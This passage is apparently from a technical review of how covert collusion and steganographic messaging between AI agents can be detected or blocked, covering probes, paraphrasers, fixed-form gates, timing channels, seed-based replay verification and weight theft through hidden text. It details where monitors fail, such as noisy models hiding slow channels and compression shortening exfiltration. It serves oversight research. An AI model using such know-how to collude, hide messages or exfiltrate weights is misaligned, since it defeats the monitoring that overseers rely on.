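With many agents, an auditor also has to work out which of them might be cooperating. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. Rose and colleagues point out that no known test is most powerful for every possible group, and in their experiments no single method performed best on every task.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for markets where competing companies' agents meet and nobody can inspect all the models. The detector would combine message statistics with timing, tool use and outcomes over many runs. For example, an auditor could shuffle the agents' names in the records and check whether the real pattern of auction winners stands out from the shuffled ones. The design is sensible, but the paper's performance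 figures are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

Ghanem also uses Pinsker's inequality to show how partial visibility weakens any such detector. If collusion changes the traffic by 0.005 nats, the auditor's advantage is at most 5 percentage points. If the auditor sees only a quarter of the colluding agents' messages, and those messages are independent, the limit falls to 2.5 points. Ghanem expects detection to become feasible above a certain rate of hidden communication, because sending more hidden bits generally distorts the traffic more. This expectation is plausible for imperfect schemes but doesn't hold for distribution-preserving ones.

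Reading conversations can mislead an auditor even when the agents hide nothing in them. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel during cooperative tasks. They used a language model to judge the conversations and measured how much the agents' actions worsened the group's result. In tests of nineteen models, neither measure was enough by itself. Some agents planned to collude but often chose harmless actions, while others colluded in ways that the conversations didn't show.

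An auditor with access to the models' internals has more evidence than one who sees only their messages. Rose and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude. They then tested the probes on blackjack games in which colluding agents passed on card counts through public signals. Claude models that read only the transcripts couldn't tell these games from honest ones without examples of that kind of signalling. Given examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games. The best probe-based method for each of four open models had an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00.

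The probes were less reliable when collusion arose without instructions, which is also harder to detect by reading transcripts. In one such environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Rose and colleagues also cite later work in which the agents knew they were being monitored. In that work, the probes still ranked most collusive cases above honest ones, but the share they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

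Some agents can exchange internal states instead of text, so a transcript doesn't contain the communication. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for these exchanges in simulated auctions. It learns what normal exchanges look like, flags unusual ones, and checks whether the receiving agent would have bid differently if the exchange had been blocked or replaced with a neutral one. Its average AUC was 0.993 when both agents used the same kind of model and 0.854 when they used different kinds.

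These scores come from favourable conditions. The colluding agents used one fixed signal, the receiver had instructions to look for it, and the scores also include cases of open collusion in text. Kaur and colleagues report that in auctions with 100 bidders, monitoring every exchange within the cartel meant checking only about 0.2% of all possible pairs, but the experimenters knew who belonged to the cartel. An auditor who didn't know would have to check many more exchanges, and could do so only for models whose internals were accessible. When rival companies run their own agents, an auditor can usually see only the messages, their timing and the outcomes.

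## Can rewriting or restricting messages close the channel?

An auditor who can't detect hidden messages may still be able to destroy them by rewording the text before it reaches the recipient, as the wartime censors did. An active monitor of this kind can treat every message the same way, so it doesn't have to decide which senders are hiding something.

The sender in the earlier example writes "warm" or "mild" depending on a message bit and a key bit. If a program between the sender and the receiver replaces either word with a random choice of the two, the receiver decodes the right bit half the time, which is no better than guessing. The program can close the channel this way without having the key or detecting a hidden message.

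A less thorough program only slows the channel down. If it swaps the two words 10% of the time, the receiver still gets 90% of the bits right, and the capacity is

1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits per choice,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Rewriting every message also affects honest senders, so a monitor has to weigh how much hidden information it removes against how much useful information it damages.

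### Wording and meaning

The usual tool for rewriting free text is a paraphraser, a language model instructed to express the same content in other words. It can remove information that the sender encoded in the choice of words, but not information encoded in the meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. In a weather report, for example, it might replace "warm" with "mild" but not "sunny" with "wet".

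Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, turn this distinction into a bound. In their model, the sender first picks a meaning M and then a wording for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps M and draws a new wording that doesn't depend on the old one. The text Y that reaches the receiver is therefore linked to the sender's text X only through the meaning, and

I(X;Y) ≤ H(M).

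H(M), the semantic entropy, measures how unpredictable the meaning of a text is, regardless of its wording. Suppose a reply can have four equally likely meanings, each with eight equally likely wordings. The sender can hide log₂ 32 = 5 bits in it, 2 in the meaning and 3 in the wording. Ideal paraphrasing removes the 3 bits in the wording but leaves the 2 in the meaning.

The bound applies to distribution-preserving senders too. A coupling can link secret bits to meanings as easily as to words, so a sender could keep every meaning at its honest probability and still send up to H(M) bits through an ideal paraphraser. Motwani and colleagues doubt that a sender could use all of this capacity in practice, partly because language is ambiguous. For example, "she has wings" may be a metaphor or may describe a bird.

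The amount of semantic entropy depends on the task. An agent that reports a measured temperature has almost no choice about what to say, while an agent that plans a project can often choose which of several steps to mention first. A monitor could shuffle the steps, but it would need to know the task well to do this safely. If the right order depends on events that the monitor can't observe, the monitor can't tell whether the task requires that order or the agent chose it to encode a message.

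### Tests of paraphrasing

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a defence in which an independent model paraphrases each output before anyone uses it. According to Motwani and colleagues, Roger and Greenblatt also used watermarking techniques to hide information in text and found the hidden information highly robust to paraphrasing. Later work has shown that error correction can help even perfectly secure schemes survive simple paraphrasing.

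Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test for hidden content. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) examined whether a reasoning model encoded useful information in the wording of its chain of thought on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the chains of thought, then trained one copy of a base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried information that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have solved fewer problems. The two copies had similar accuracy, so Roger concluded that encoded reasoning does not play a significant role on MATH.

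The paraphraser may have missed some of the encoding. If it broke only a fifth of the links between wording and hidden content, the full effect would be five times the small gap between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points. Written reasoning as a whole adds more than 50 points, so even on this pessimistic assumption encoded wording would explain only a small part of its value.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that both results of such a test are ambiguous. If a code survives paraphrasing, both copies can learn it and will perform equally well. If the paraphraser damages the reasoning, the second copy will do worse even if there was no code. Anthropic used the same kind of test to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

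To test how well paraphrasers remove codes, the researchers trained a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write summaries of invented loan applications and to decide from a summary alone whether to approve the loan. The correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The summaries never stated the nationality, but each contained a simple code for it. The researchers tried six codes, and the model always made the correct decision when the summaries were not paraphrased.

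They then used the original version of the same model to paraphrase 1,000 new summaries for each code. They tried mild instructions, adapted from Roger's, to keep every detail, and aggressive instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the content. The table shows the share of correct decisions after paraphrasing; guessing would give 50%.

| Code for nationality | Where the signal is | Mild paraphrasing | Aggressive paraphrasing |
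|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | Formatting | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Formatting | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | Meaning | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% |

Mild paraphrasing fully removed only one of the six codes. Aggressive paraphrasing disrupted all four codes in formatting or wording, but it hardly affected the two in meaning. (The score of 38% is below chance, so those summaries still carried some of the signal, in reverse.)

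These results show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't reliably indicate how often it would. The researchers planted the codes and trained the model on explicit examples, and a code that a model developed by itself might be less consistent and easier to disrupt. Each code also repeated a single fact throughout the summary. The published distribution-preserving schemes for language models are much more fragile because the receiver needs the exact tokens, so a good paraphraser should work better against them than against the crude codes in the table.

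### What paraphrasing costs

Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the content. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 600 pairs of original and paraphrased summaries. It judged that 97% of the mild paraphrases preserved the content, but only 84% of the aggressive ones. Some paraphrases changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000" and "12 years" to "a decade and a half". One changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742, making them twelve times as high.

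Such errors affected decisions. The researchers gave 2,000 summaries without any code to a model trained to judge loans from ordinary summaries. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered its overall accuracy from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because vaguer wording hid warning signs such as high expenses.

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while the model is still working can also disrupt the reasoning. In one exploratory experiment, asking a model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. Paraphrasing messages between agents delays each message, and two agents may end up with different records of the same conversation.

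A paraphraser could also learn to reveal hidden content instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues worked with a model that reasoned about coin flips in code words, such as "Sun" for heads. They rewarded a small paraphraser for rewriting this reasoning so that a model without the code could use it as well as the first model could, and penalised it if the first model's answer changed. The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the first model's advantage over the second. However, this training requires tasks with known answers and access to a model that uses the code, which an overseer may not have.

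### A fixed list of permitted messages

If the receiver doesn't need free text, a monitor can use a canonical interface instead of a paraphraser. A canonical interface is a gate that matches each message to one of K standard forms and delivers only that form. The sender's original wording, spelling and punctuation never reach the receiver.

Pandey and colleagues added such a gate to their incident-routing task. Each message lists the part of the system that failed, the severity and a short summary. The first two fields determine which of 16 routes applies. The gate reads those fields with the same program the receiver uses and delivers one of 16 fixed texts, or the word REJECT if it can't find a valid route. It doesn't need access to the private record behind the message.

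To see how much such a gate lets through, let S be everything the sender knows and C the form that arrives. Then

I(S;C) = H(C) − H(C|S) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ K.

The first inequality holds because H(C|S) can't be negative. The second holds because entropy is highest when all K forms are equally likely, which gives log₂ K bits. Sixteen forms can therefore carry at most 4 bits, and adding REJECT raises the limit to 4.09 bits. In the earlier estimate, a 500-token free-text reply could hide up to 250 bits.

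The limit doesn't depend on the sender's intelligence or hiding method. A shared key doesn't raise it either, because the receiver still gets one of the same K forms. The gate can be a short deterministic program, so it is much easier to check than a language model that paraphrases.

In this task, the gate also leaves the receiver's decisions unchanged, because the receiver uses only the two fields that the gate preserves. Pandey and colleagues confirmed this in all 57,344 comparisons. The gate preserves mistakes too, so if a sender names the wrong route, the gate delivers the standard form for that wrong route.

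### When the task determines the form

In the routing task, the 4 bits specify the route, which the receiver is supposed to learn. Four bits would be enough to reveal several private facts, but if the sender always routes correctly, the route determines the form, so the form reveals nothing about the record beyond the route. To reveal more, the sender must sometimes send a wrong form.

Let ε be the share of messages with the wrong form. Beyond the correct route, the forms can reveal at most

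h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

bits per message. The first term is the information in whether there is an error at all. The second is the information in which of the K − 1 wrong forms the sender chose. In the experiment, the leaking sender made 115 errors in 8,192 messages, a rate of 1.4%. With 17 possible forms, the limit is 0.163 bits per message for everything private in the record.

Pandey and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a single private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route. The most revealing strategy is to make errors only when the bit is 1. An error then reveals the whole bit, which contributes ε bits on average. A correct message also reveals a little, because it makes 0 slightly more likely than 1. For error rates up to one half, adding the two contributions gives a maximum of

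1 − (1 − ε) h( (½ − ε)/(1 − ε) ) ≤ 2ε.

The expression on the left is 0 when ε is 0 and 1 when ε is ½. Between those points it curves upwards, so it stays below the line 2ε. At an error rate of 1.4%, the simple limit is 0.028 bits, and the exact maximum is about half that. However the receiver decodes the message, its guesses about the private bit are right between 48.6% and 51.4% of the time.

A shared key doesn't help the sender here either. For any fixed key, the leak is at most twice the sender's error rate with that key, so the average leak over all keys is at most twice the average error rate. This guarantee is stronger than any that message audits can give, because a shared key can hide a leak even from an auditor with trusted private records.

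In the experiment, the receiver could recover the leaking sender's private bit every time without the gate, but adding the gate reduced the same decoding method's accuracy to 49.95%.

The guarantee applies to each message separately, so small leaks about a fact that doesn't change can add up. Suppose a customer's private bit is fixed, and a sender misroutes 2.8% of incidents when the bit is 1 and none when it is 0. The sender's average error rate is still 1.4%. Over 100 incidents from a customer whose bit is 1, the chance of at least one error is about 94%, and a receiver who later learned the correct routes could identify the bit. An operator should check both the number of errors and whether they cluster around particular customers. The gate also can't hide what the correct route itself reveals. If one kind of fault occurs only at a certain hospital, a correctly routed report identifies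 the hospital.

### What a fixed list can't express

The routing task suits a canonical interface because the receiver needs only two fields. Even in this task, the gate removes the short summary, which an engineer might want to read. Pandey and colleagues don't extend their result to receivers that need free text, which many agents need. For example, an agent that reviews code has to explain what is wrong, and two agents negotiating a contract may need to propose terms that nobody listed in advance.

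A related problem arises when an incident involves an unforeseen kind of fault. The sender must then either choose a form that doesn't quite fit or have its message rejected. An operator could pass rejected messages to a person, who would read the full text and decide what the receiving agent should know. This keeps the free text away from the receiving agent but is practical only if rejections are rare.

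Doubling the number of permitted forms adds only one bit to the limit, so a message chosen from 1,000 forms can carry at most 10 bits. A message with ten fields and four permitted values in each has more than a million possible forms but can carry at most 20 bits. A single free-text field adds far more than that, so a designer who wants more expressive messages should add fields with listed values before allowing free text.

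The tighter limits also hold only when the task almost completely determines the form. If a planning agent can choose among four equally good next steps, it can convey 2 bits through its choice without making a mistake. The error rate then no longer limits the leak, though the log₂ K bound still applies.

### Timing, length and silence

A gate that checks only content leaves other ways to signal. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which AI agents can't open network connections themselves. An agent has to submit a structured request, which a gateway carries out if it fits a task the agent declared in advance. The design includes several measures against hidden communication.

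| What the sender can vary | Proposed measure | What the sender can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Fixed schemas that list the permitted values for each field | Which permitted values to send |
| Length | Padding to blocks of a fixed size | How many blocks to fill |
| Timing | Release in fixed time windows | Which window to use |
| Whether to send anything | Limits on the rate and number of requests | Whether to send a message or stay silent |

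Padding adds filler to short messages until all messages have the same length. Without it, a sender that could choose among eight lengths could convey 3 bits per message through length alone. In AgenticOS, the gateway adds random filler. The gateway has to generate the filler itself, because a sender that supplied it could hide a message in it.

The timing of a short message can carry more information than its content. Suppose an agent may send one of 16 forms at any second within a minute. The form carries at most 4 bits, but the choice of second can carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. If the gateway holds every message until the end of the minute, the receiver can't see which second the agent chose.

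A limit on the number of messages works best when combined with fixed delivery times. An agent that sends ten messages a day, each with one of 16 forms, can convey 40 bits through their content. If it can also choose which ten of the day's 1,440 minutes to send them in, it can convey another 83 bits. If the gateway delivers messages only at ten fixed times and the agent may skip any of them, the agent has 17 options at each time (16 forms or silence), and the daily total falls to about 41 bits.

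Zhao and colleagues aim to make hidden channels slow and easy to monitor, and accept that these measures can't remove them completely. AgenticOS is a design, and they report no measurements of how much hidden capacity would remain in a working system. They also acknowledge that fixed time windows and repeated checks add delay. An agent that sends a daily report could wait for the next window, but one that reports critical failures would need shorter windows, which would leave a larger timing channel.

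## Can re-running the model expose hidden messages?

Paraphrasers and gates change a message without checking how the sender chose it. An operator who runs the model can check this by fixing the sampler's random numbers in advance and running the model again. This can expose even a sender that preserves the distribution exactly, which seems to contradict the proof that no monitor can detect such a sender.

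### One draw from three tokens

In the earlier weather example, the next token is "sunny", "cloudy" or "wet". One common kind of sampler turns its seed into a number u between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains u.

| Token | Probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| cloudy | 1/4 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| wet | 1/4 | 0.75 to 1 |

Suppose the seed gives u = 0.62, so an honest sampler must write "cloudy". A sender who replaces the random choice with bits of an encrypted message writes whichever token those bits select, perhaps "sunny". The text alone gives a monitor no reason for suspicion, because "sunny" comes up half the time anyway, but a monitor that also has the seed can calculate u and see that the token should have been "cloudy".

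Over many draws, this sender writes the three words exactly as often as an honest one. But the message has nothing to do with the seed, so the sender's token matches the prescribed one only by chance, with probability

(1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 3/8.

The chance of ten matches in a row is about 1 in 18,000.

The proof of undetectability still holds, because it concerns a monitor that sees only the text. A monitor with the seed sees pairs of seeds and texts, and the distribution of those pairs does change. An honest sampler writes the prescribed token with probability 1, while the hiding sender writes it with that token's ordinary probability p. Cachin's measure of detectability, the relative entropy between honest and hiding senders, is therefore

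Σ p log₂(1/p) = 1.5 bits per token,

which is exactly the entropy that the sender was using to carry the message.

The check works only if the sender can't choose the seed, because otherwise the sender could pick one that fits the message. *Sable* (2026), a method for proving cryptographically that a provider ran a model correctly, shows one way to prevent this. It computes the seed from the prompt, the sampling settings, a code that identifies the model's weights, and a random value supplied by the customer. It uses SHA-256, a standard function whose output nobody can predict without running it. Having the customer supply the random value suits a customer who distrusts the provider, but if the customer might be the receiver of a hidden message, a party independent of both should supply it.

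### How replay verification works

Rinberg and colleagues designed their version of replay verification for an inference server that an attacker fully controls. The attacker wants to send the model's weights to an accomplice who poses as a customer, and can do so only through the text of the replies. The accomplice may choose the prompts and may know the model's exact probabilities. The defence has five steps:

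1. A trusted system fixes the seed before the server starts writing.
2. A log that the server can't alter records the prompt, the reply, the seed and the versions of the model and code.
3. A separate, trusted verification server picks replies from the log at random, so that the attacker can't predict which ones it will check.
4. The verification server runs its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position.
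5. It scores the tokens in the reply by how well they fit the seed, and a security team reviews significant discrepancies.

In the fourth step, the verifier feeds the whole recorded reply to the model at once, and the model computes the probabilities at every position from the tokens that the server actually sent. If the model generated a new reply instead, one harmless difference early on could change everything after it, because a model that has written "the cat sat on" continues differently from one that has written "the cat sat beside". The same hardware also typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second when reading a recorded reply as when generating text.

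The verifier can check a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of n replies misses all of them with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% at about 460 replies. Sampling works well against the theft of a whole model, which takes many replies. But a stolen key may fit in one reply, so the verifier would have to check nearly all the traffic to be confident of catching it.

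### Why honest servers fail some checks

A fixed seed determines the sampler's random choices, but rounding can still change the probabilities it samples from. These rounding differences can cause problems for a receiver on another machine, and they also affect the verifier. They can arise because the order of addition can change a rounded sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each step rounds back down to 100, but if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

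These differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change the token when u falls very close to a boundary. In the weather example, the server might compute the boundary between "cloudy" and "wet" as 0.75001, while the verifier might compute it as 0.74999. If u is 0.75, an honest server outputs "cloudy" and the verifier gets "wet".

The order of additions can change even on a single machine. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor groups its additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a computation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a customer different results, because the same request can be in a different batch each time. In one test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and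 produced 80 different replies.

Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this happens with a fixed seed. They sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and arranged the replies as a tree that branches wherever two replies first differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they repeated the experiment with a small Llama model on their own machine, the figure rose to 99.8%, so most of the variation probably came from the hosted service rather than the sampling method.

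Engineers can remove much of this noise. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and a small Qwen model then gave identical output in 1,000 runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this added about 61.5% overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a system that generates text the fast way, checks it against a repeatable calculation, and redoes any part that doesn't match. This limits the extra overhead to requests that need repeatable output.

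Matching results across different kinds of processor is harder. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, and got results identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia processors. Other parts of the model, such as attention, can still produce different results. *Vosti* (2026) adds that repeatable arithmetic is not enough if the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results supplies different inputs.

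If re-running the model always reproduced an honest server's output exactly, a single mismatch would prove that the server had departed from its instructions. Until re-runs are that exact, a verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and a sender can try to hide messages in them.

### Scoring a mismatch

A verifier can learn more from a mismatch by asking how close the decision was. Many inference programs, including the widely used vLLM, choose tokens by a method that makes this easy to measure. The seed gives each token i a random bonus gᵢ, and the sampler picks the token with the highest total

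zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. If the bonuses come from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use these totals in a test called Token-DiFR. A token's score is the prescribed token's total minus its own, with a cap on extreme values. The score is zero if the server sent the prescribed token.

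Here is one draw from the weather example at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Model's score | Bonus from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| cloudy | −1.39 | 1.60 | 0.21 |
| wet | −1.39 | 0.85 | −0.54 |

With this seed, the server should send "cloudy". If it sends "sunny" instead, the mismatch scores 0.70, a gap that rounding rarely causes. If the bonus for "sunny" had been 0.90, both words would have had totals of about 0.21, and an honest server might have sent either one.

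Karvonen and colleagues tested this score on three open models, using different processors and software to create realistic noise. More than 98% of tokens matched, and where they didn't, usually only two or three tokens were plausible. They mainly wanted to catch providers who secretly run a cheaper version of a model, but one test is close to the problem of hidden messages. In that test, the server ran the right model and settings with the wrong seed. Its text followed the honest distribution, as a distribution-preserving sender's would, but its tokens were not the ones the correct seed prescribed. On two models with 8 billion parameters, Token-DiFR reliably detected the wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens.

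### How much can still get out

Rinberg and colleagues used the same idea to limit theft. They score each token by estimating how likely an honest run with the same seed would be to produce it, allowing for ordinary numerical noise. A token is "safe" if this likelihood is above a threshold. Otherwise, it is "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top before the random bonuses were added, and "dangerous" if not.

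They then counted the tokens the verifier would accept at each position. The sender can't convey anything where the verifier would accept only one token, and can convey at most one bit where it would accept two. A suspicious token counts for more, up to 3 bits if the verifier uses the model's eight highest-ranked tokens as its cutoff. This gives an upper limit on how much the sender can convey, whatever the hiding method.

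The researchers measured the limit on replies to 500 real chat prompts, using four models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum. They conclude that theft would take more than 200 times as long, so a theft that would otherwise take two days would take over a year.

The slowdown depends heavily on the maximum rate used for comparison. The researchers' baseline is a sender who may use any token in the vocabulary, which allows about 16 bits per token. A sender who used all of that would produce gibberish and be noticed. Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token. The distribution-preserving scheme Discop hid 0.176 bits per token on a small Chinese chat model, so a limit of 0.08 would slow a similar sender by a factor of about two. A sender who could otherwise hide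 0.5 bits per token would slow down by a factor of about six. But the limit assumes that the sender exploits every choice the verifier would tolerate, and a real sender would probably hide much less.

The limit also appears to hold only if suspicious tokens stay as rare as they are in honest traffic. An operator therefore has to track how often they occur as well as look for dangerous ones.

The paper is inconsistent about false alarms. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01%, but its discussion describes the rate only as "minimal". It also reports that about 0.1% of honest tokens on the large Qwen model got the worst possible likelihood score, before the verifier considered their rank. An appendix uses 0.1% as its example of a tolerable rate, with a much looser limit of just under 1 bit per token.

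These rates are per token, so the difference matters for whole replies. If false alarms occur independently, a 500-token reply has about a 5% chance of containing at least one when the rate is 0.01%, and about a 39% chance when it is 0.1%.

Later results from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow a rough check of the abstract's figure. They applied the three categories to honest replies from Llama 3.2 3B and found at least one dangerous token in 98.4% of randomly drawn series of 250 replies. This implies that about four of the 250 original replies contained one, which is roughly 0.008% of tokens if each had only one. The abstract's figure is therefore plausible for that model, but an operator who accused a server at its first dangerous token would still eventually accuse almost every honest server.

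### Stealing a compressed model

A thief can partly offset a slower channel by making the model smaller. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the duration of a theft in days as

T = M / (E × N × s).

M is the size of the compressed model in bits, E is the number of bits sent to each account per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can hold hidden data. The theft takes 200 times as long if s is cut by a factor of 200, and compressing the model 16-fold reduces the time to one-sixteenth.

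A thief can compress a model more heavily than a company that needs it to run quickly for everyday use, because the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. They believe larger models may compress better and estimate that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is achievable.

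Suppose replay verification lengthened a two-day theft to 400 days. A 16-fold compression would cut that to 25 days, and a 100-fold compression to four. A longer theft gives the owner more chances to notice it by other means. If the owner has a 1% chance of noticing each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability 0.99ᵀ, which is about 2% for 400 days and 78% for 25.

### Adding up evidence across replies

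A sender who spreads a message across many replies may leave too little evidence in any one of them for a monitor to detect. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a test that combines evidence from many replies and limits the overall risk of a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues.

The test uses both the mismatches and how close each decision was, because so many honest replies contain a mismatch that counting those replies isn't enough. Honest servers sent a different token from the prescribed one roughly 10% to 40% of the time at the closest decisions, but less than 0.1% of the time at the most clear-cut ones.

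Suppose 10% of honest replies contain a mismatch with a wide gap. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5 after each reply that contains such a mismatch, and multiplies it by 5/9 after each reply that doesn't. For an honest server, the average factor is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1.

An honest server's score has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200, by Ville's inequality, which the earlier test for whole conversations also uses. If a compromised server produces these mismatches in half its replies, its score typically reaches 200 after about ten replies.

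The real test averages seven such scores, each with a different minimum gap, and adjusts the factors as it runs. It first estimates the honest rates from replies the operator trusts. The total risk of a false alarm is 1%, including the risk from errors in those estimates.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four models, against a sender who knew the seed and one who didn't. For each setting, they drew 1,000 series of 250 replies. The last two columns of the table are for the fastest channel they tested with a sender who knew the seed.

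| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Median replies to alarm, seed unknown | Bits per token, seed known | Series caught, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The test detected the sender without the seed in every series and never flagged an honest server. It worked well against a sender with the seed on the two models with little numerical noise, but almost always failed on the two noisier ones. Keeping the seed away from the program that picks the tokens is therefore a large part of the defence. An operator could do this by running the sampler on a separate, trusted machine.

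The undetected channels were slow but could still carry a useful secret. At 0.030 bits per token, 250 replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 70,000 tokens) could hold about 2,100 bits, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys. The receiver in these tests also needed the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which some providers don't give to customers. Withholding these probabilities would stop this decoder, but a slower one might work without them.

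The researchers also ran the older three-category check on the same replies, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. It missed the sender without the seed in every series, because that sender used only tokens the model ranked highly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who let operators decide how to combine scores across replies, but it shows that even a good score for single tokens needs a good rule for combining those scores.

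The new test's guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were when the monitor learned how often honest replies mismatch. A software update or a new kind of customer can change those rates, and the operator would then have to measure them again. The operator also has to be sure that the server was honest while the rates were being measured. The 1,000 series all came from the same pool of 250 replies per setting, so the scores might not be perfect in another deployment.

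### Who can replay a model

To replay a reply, a verifier needs the weights, the complete prompt, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. A company can have all of these for its own servers. Anyone can download an open model, but a customer who wants to check a provider's replies also needs the provider's seeds. Karvonen and colleagues point out that customers can avoid needing the seeds by asking for replies at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect. These spot checks can reveal a misconfigured server, but they don't cover replies at other temperatures.

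The prompt has to match in every detail, including parts that users never see. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the results for up to 37.6% of prompts. The sampling procedure can also be complicated. Many providers speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject, and Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested their method on such systems.

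Customers of closed models don't have the weights or any hidden instructions in the prompt, so they can't replay the computation behind a reply. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, offers them a cryptographic proof. The provider publishes a code that commits it to a particular model, then proves for each reply that it holds a matching record of the computation, without revealing the weights. But the design is meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and it explicitly doesn't protect against small changes to the output. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and still leave ample room for a hidden message. *Sable* is stricter because its proof covers the sampling decision for every token in the reply.

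### When the model itself is the sender

Re-running the model confirms that a reply follows from the recorded weights, prompt and seed, but it doesn't show whether the model, working exactly as specified, hides information in its replies.

Suppose someone has trained a model to summarise medical files and to write "large" if the patient has a certain diagnosis and "big" otherwise. The verifier runs the same weights on the same file with the same seed and gets the same tokens, so the reply passes. The earlier calculation, in which fixing the seed left the sender no room to hide anything, applied only to a single, fixed prompt. Here the secret is in the prompt, so the text can depend on it and still match the prescribed tokens.

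The same is true of indirect prompt injection, because the recorded prompt includes the planted instructions and the verifier's copy of the model follows them too.

| Source of the hidden message | Result of a replay |
|---|---|
| A compromised sampler chooses the tokens | Mismatches, though a slow channel may stay within the noise |
| Someone edits the reply after the model has written it | Mismatches wherever the words have changed |
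| The server secretly runs different weights | Usually more mismatches than honest noise would cause |
| A program generates several replies and chooses which to send | No mismatch, unless the rules also limit and record retries |
| Training has taught the model to encode information | No mismatch |
| Instructions in the prompt make the model encode information | No mismatch |
| The sender varies when a reply arrives | No mismatch, because the verifier checks only the text |

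## Can hidden messages be found through their effects?

Re-running a model can't expose a code the model learned in training. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proposes measuring how much a text helps its readers instead. Senders hide messages for a purpose, as Simmons's prisoners did to plan an escape, so a hidden message is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. An auditor can give the same text to the suspected receiver and to an equally capable reader who doesn't have the code. If the text helps the receiver much more than the other reader, it probably contains information that only the receiver can use.

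### Why reasoning has no cover distribution

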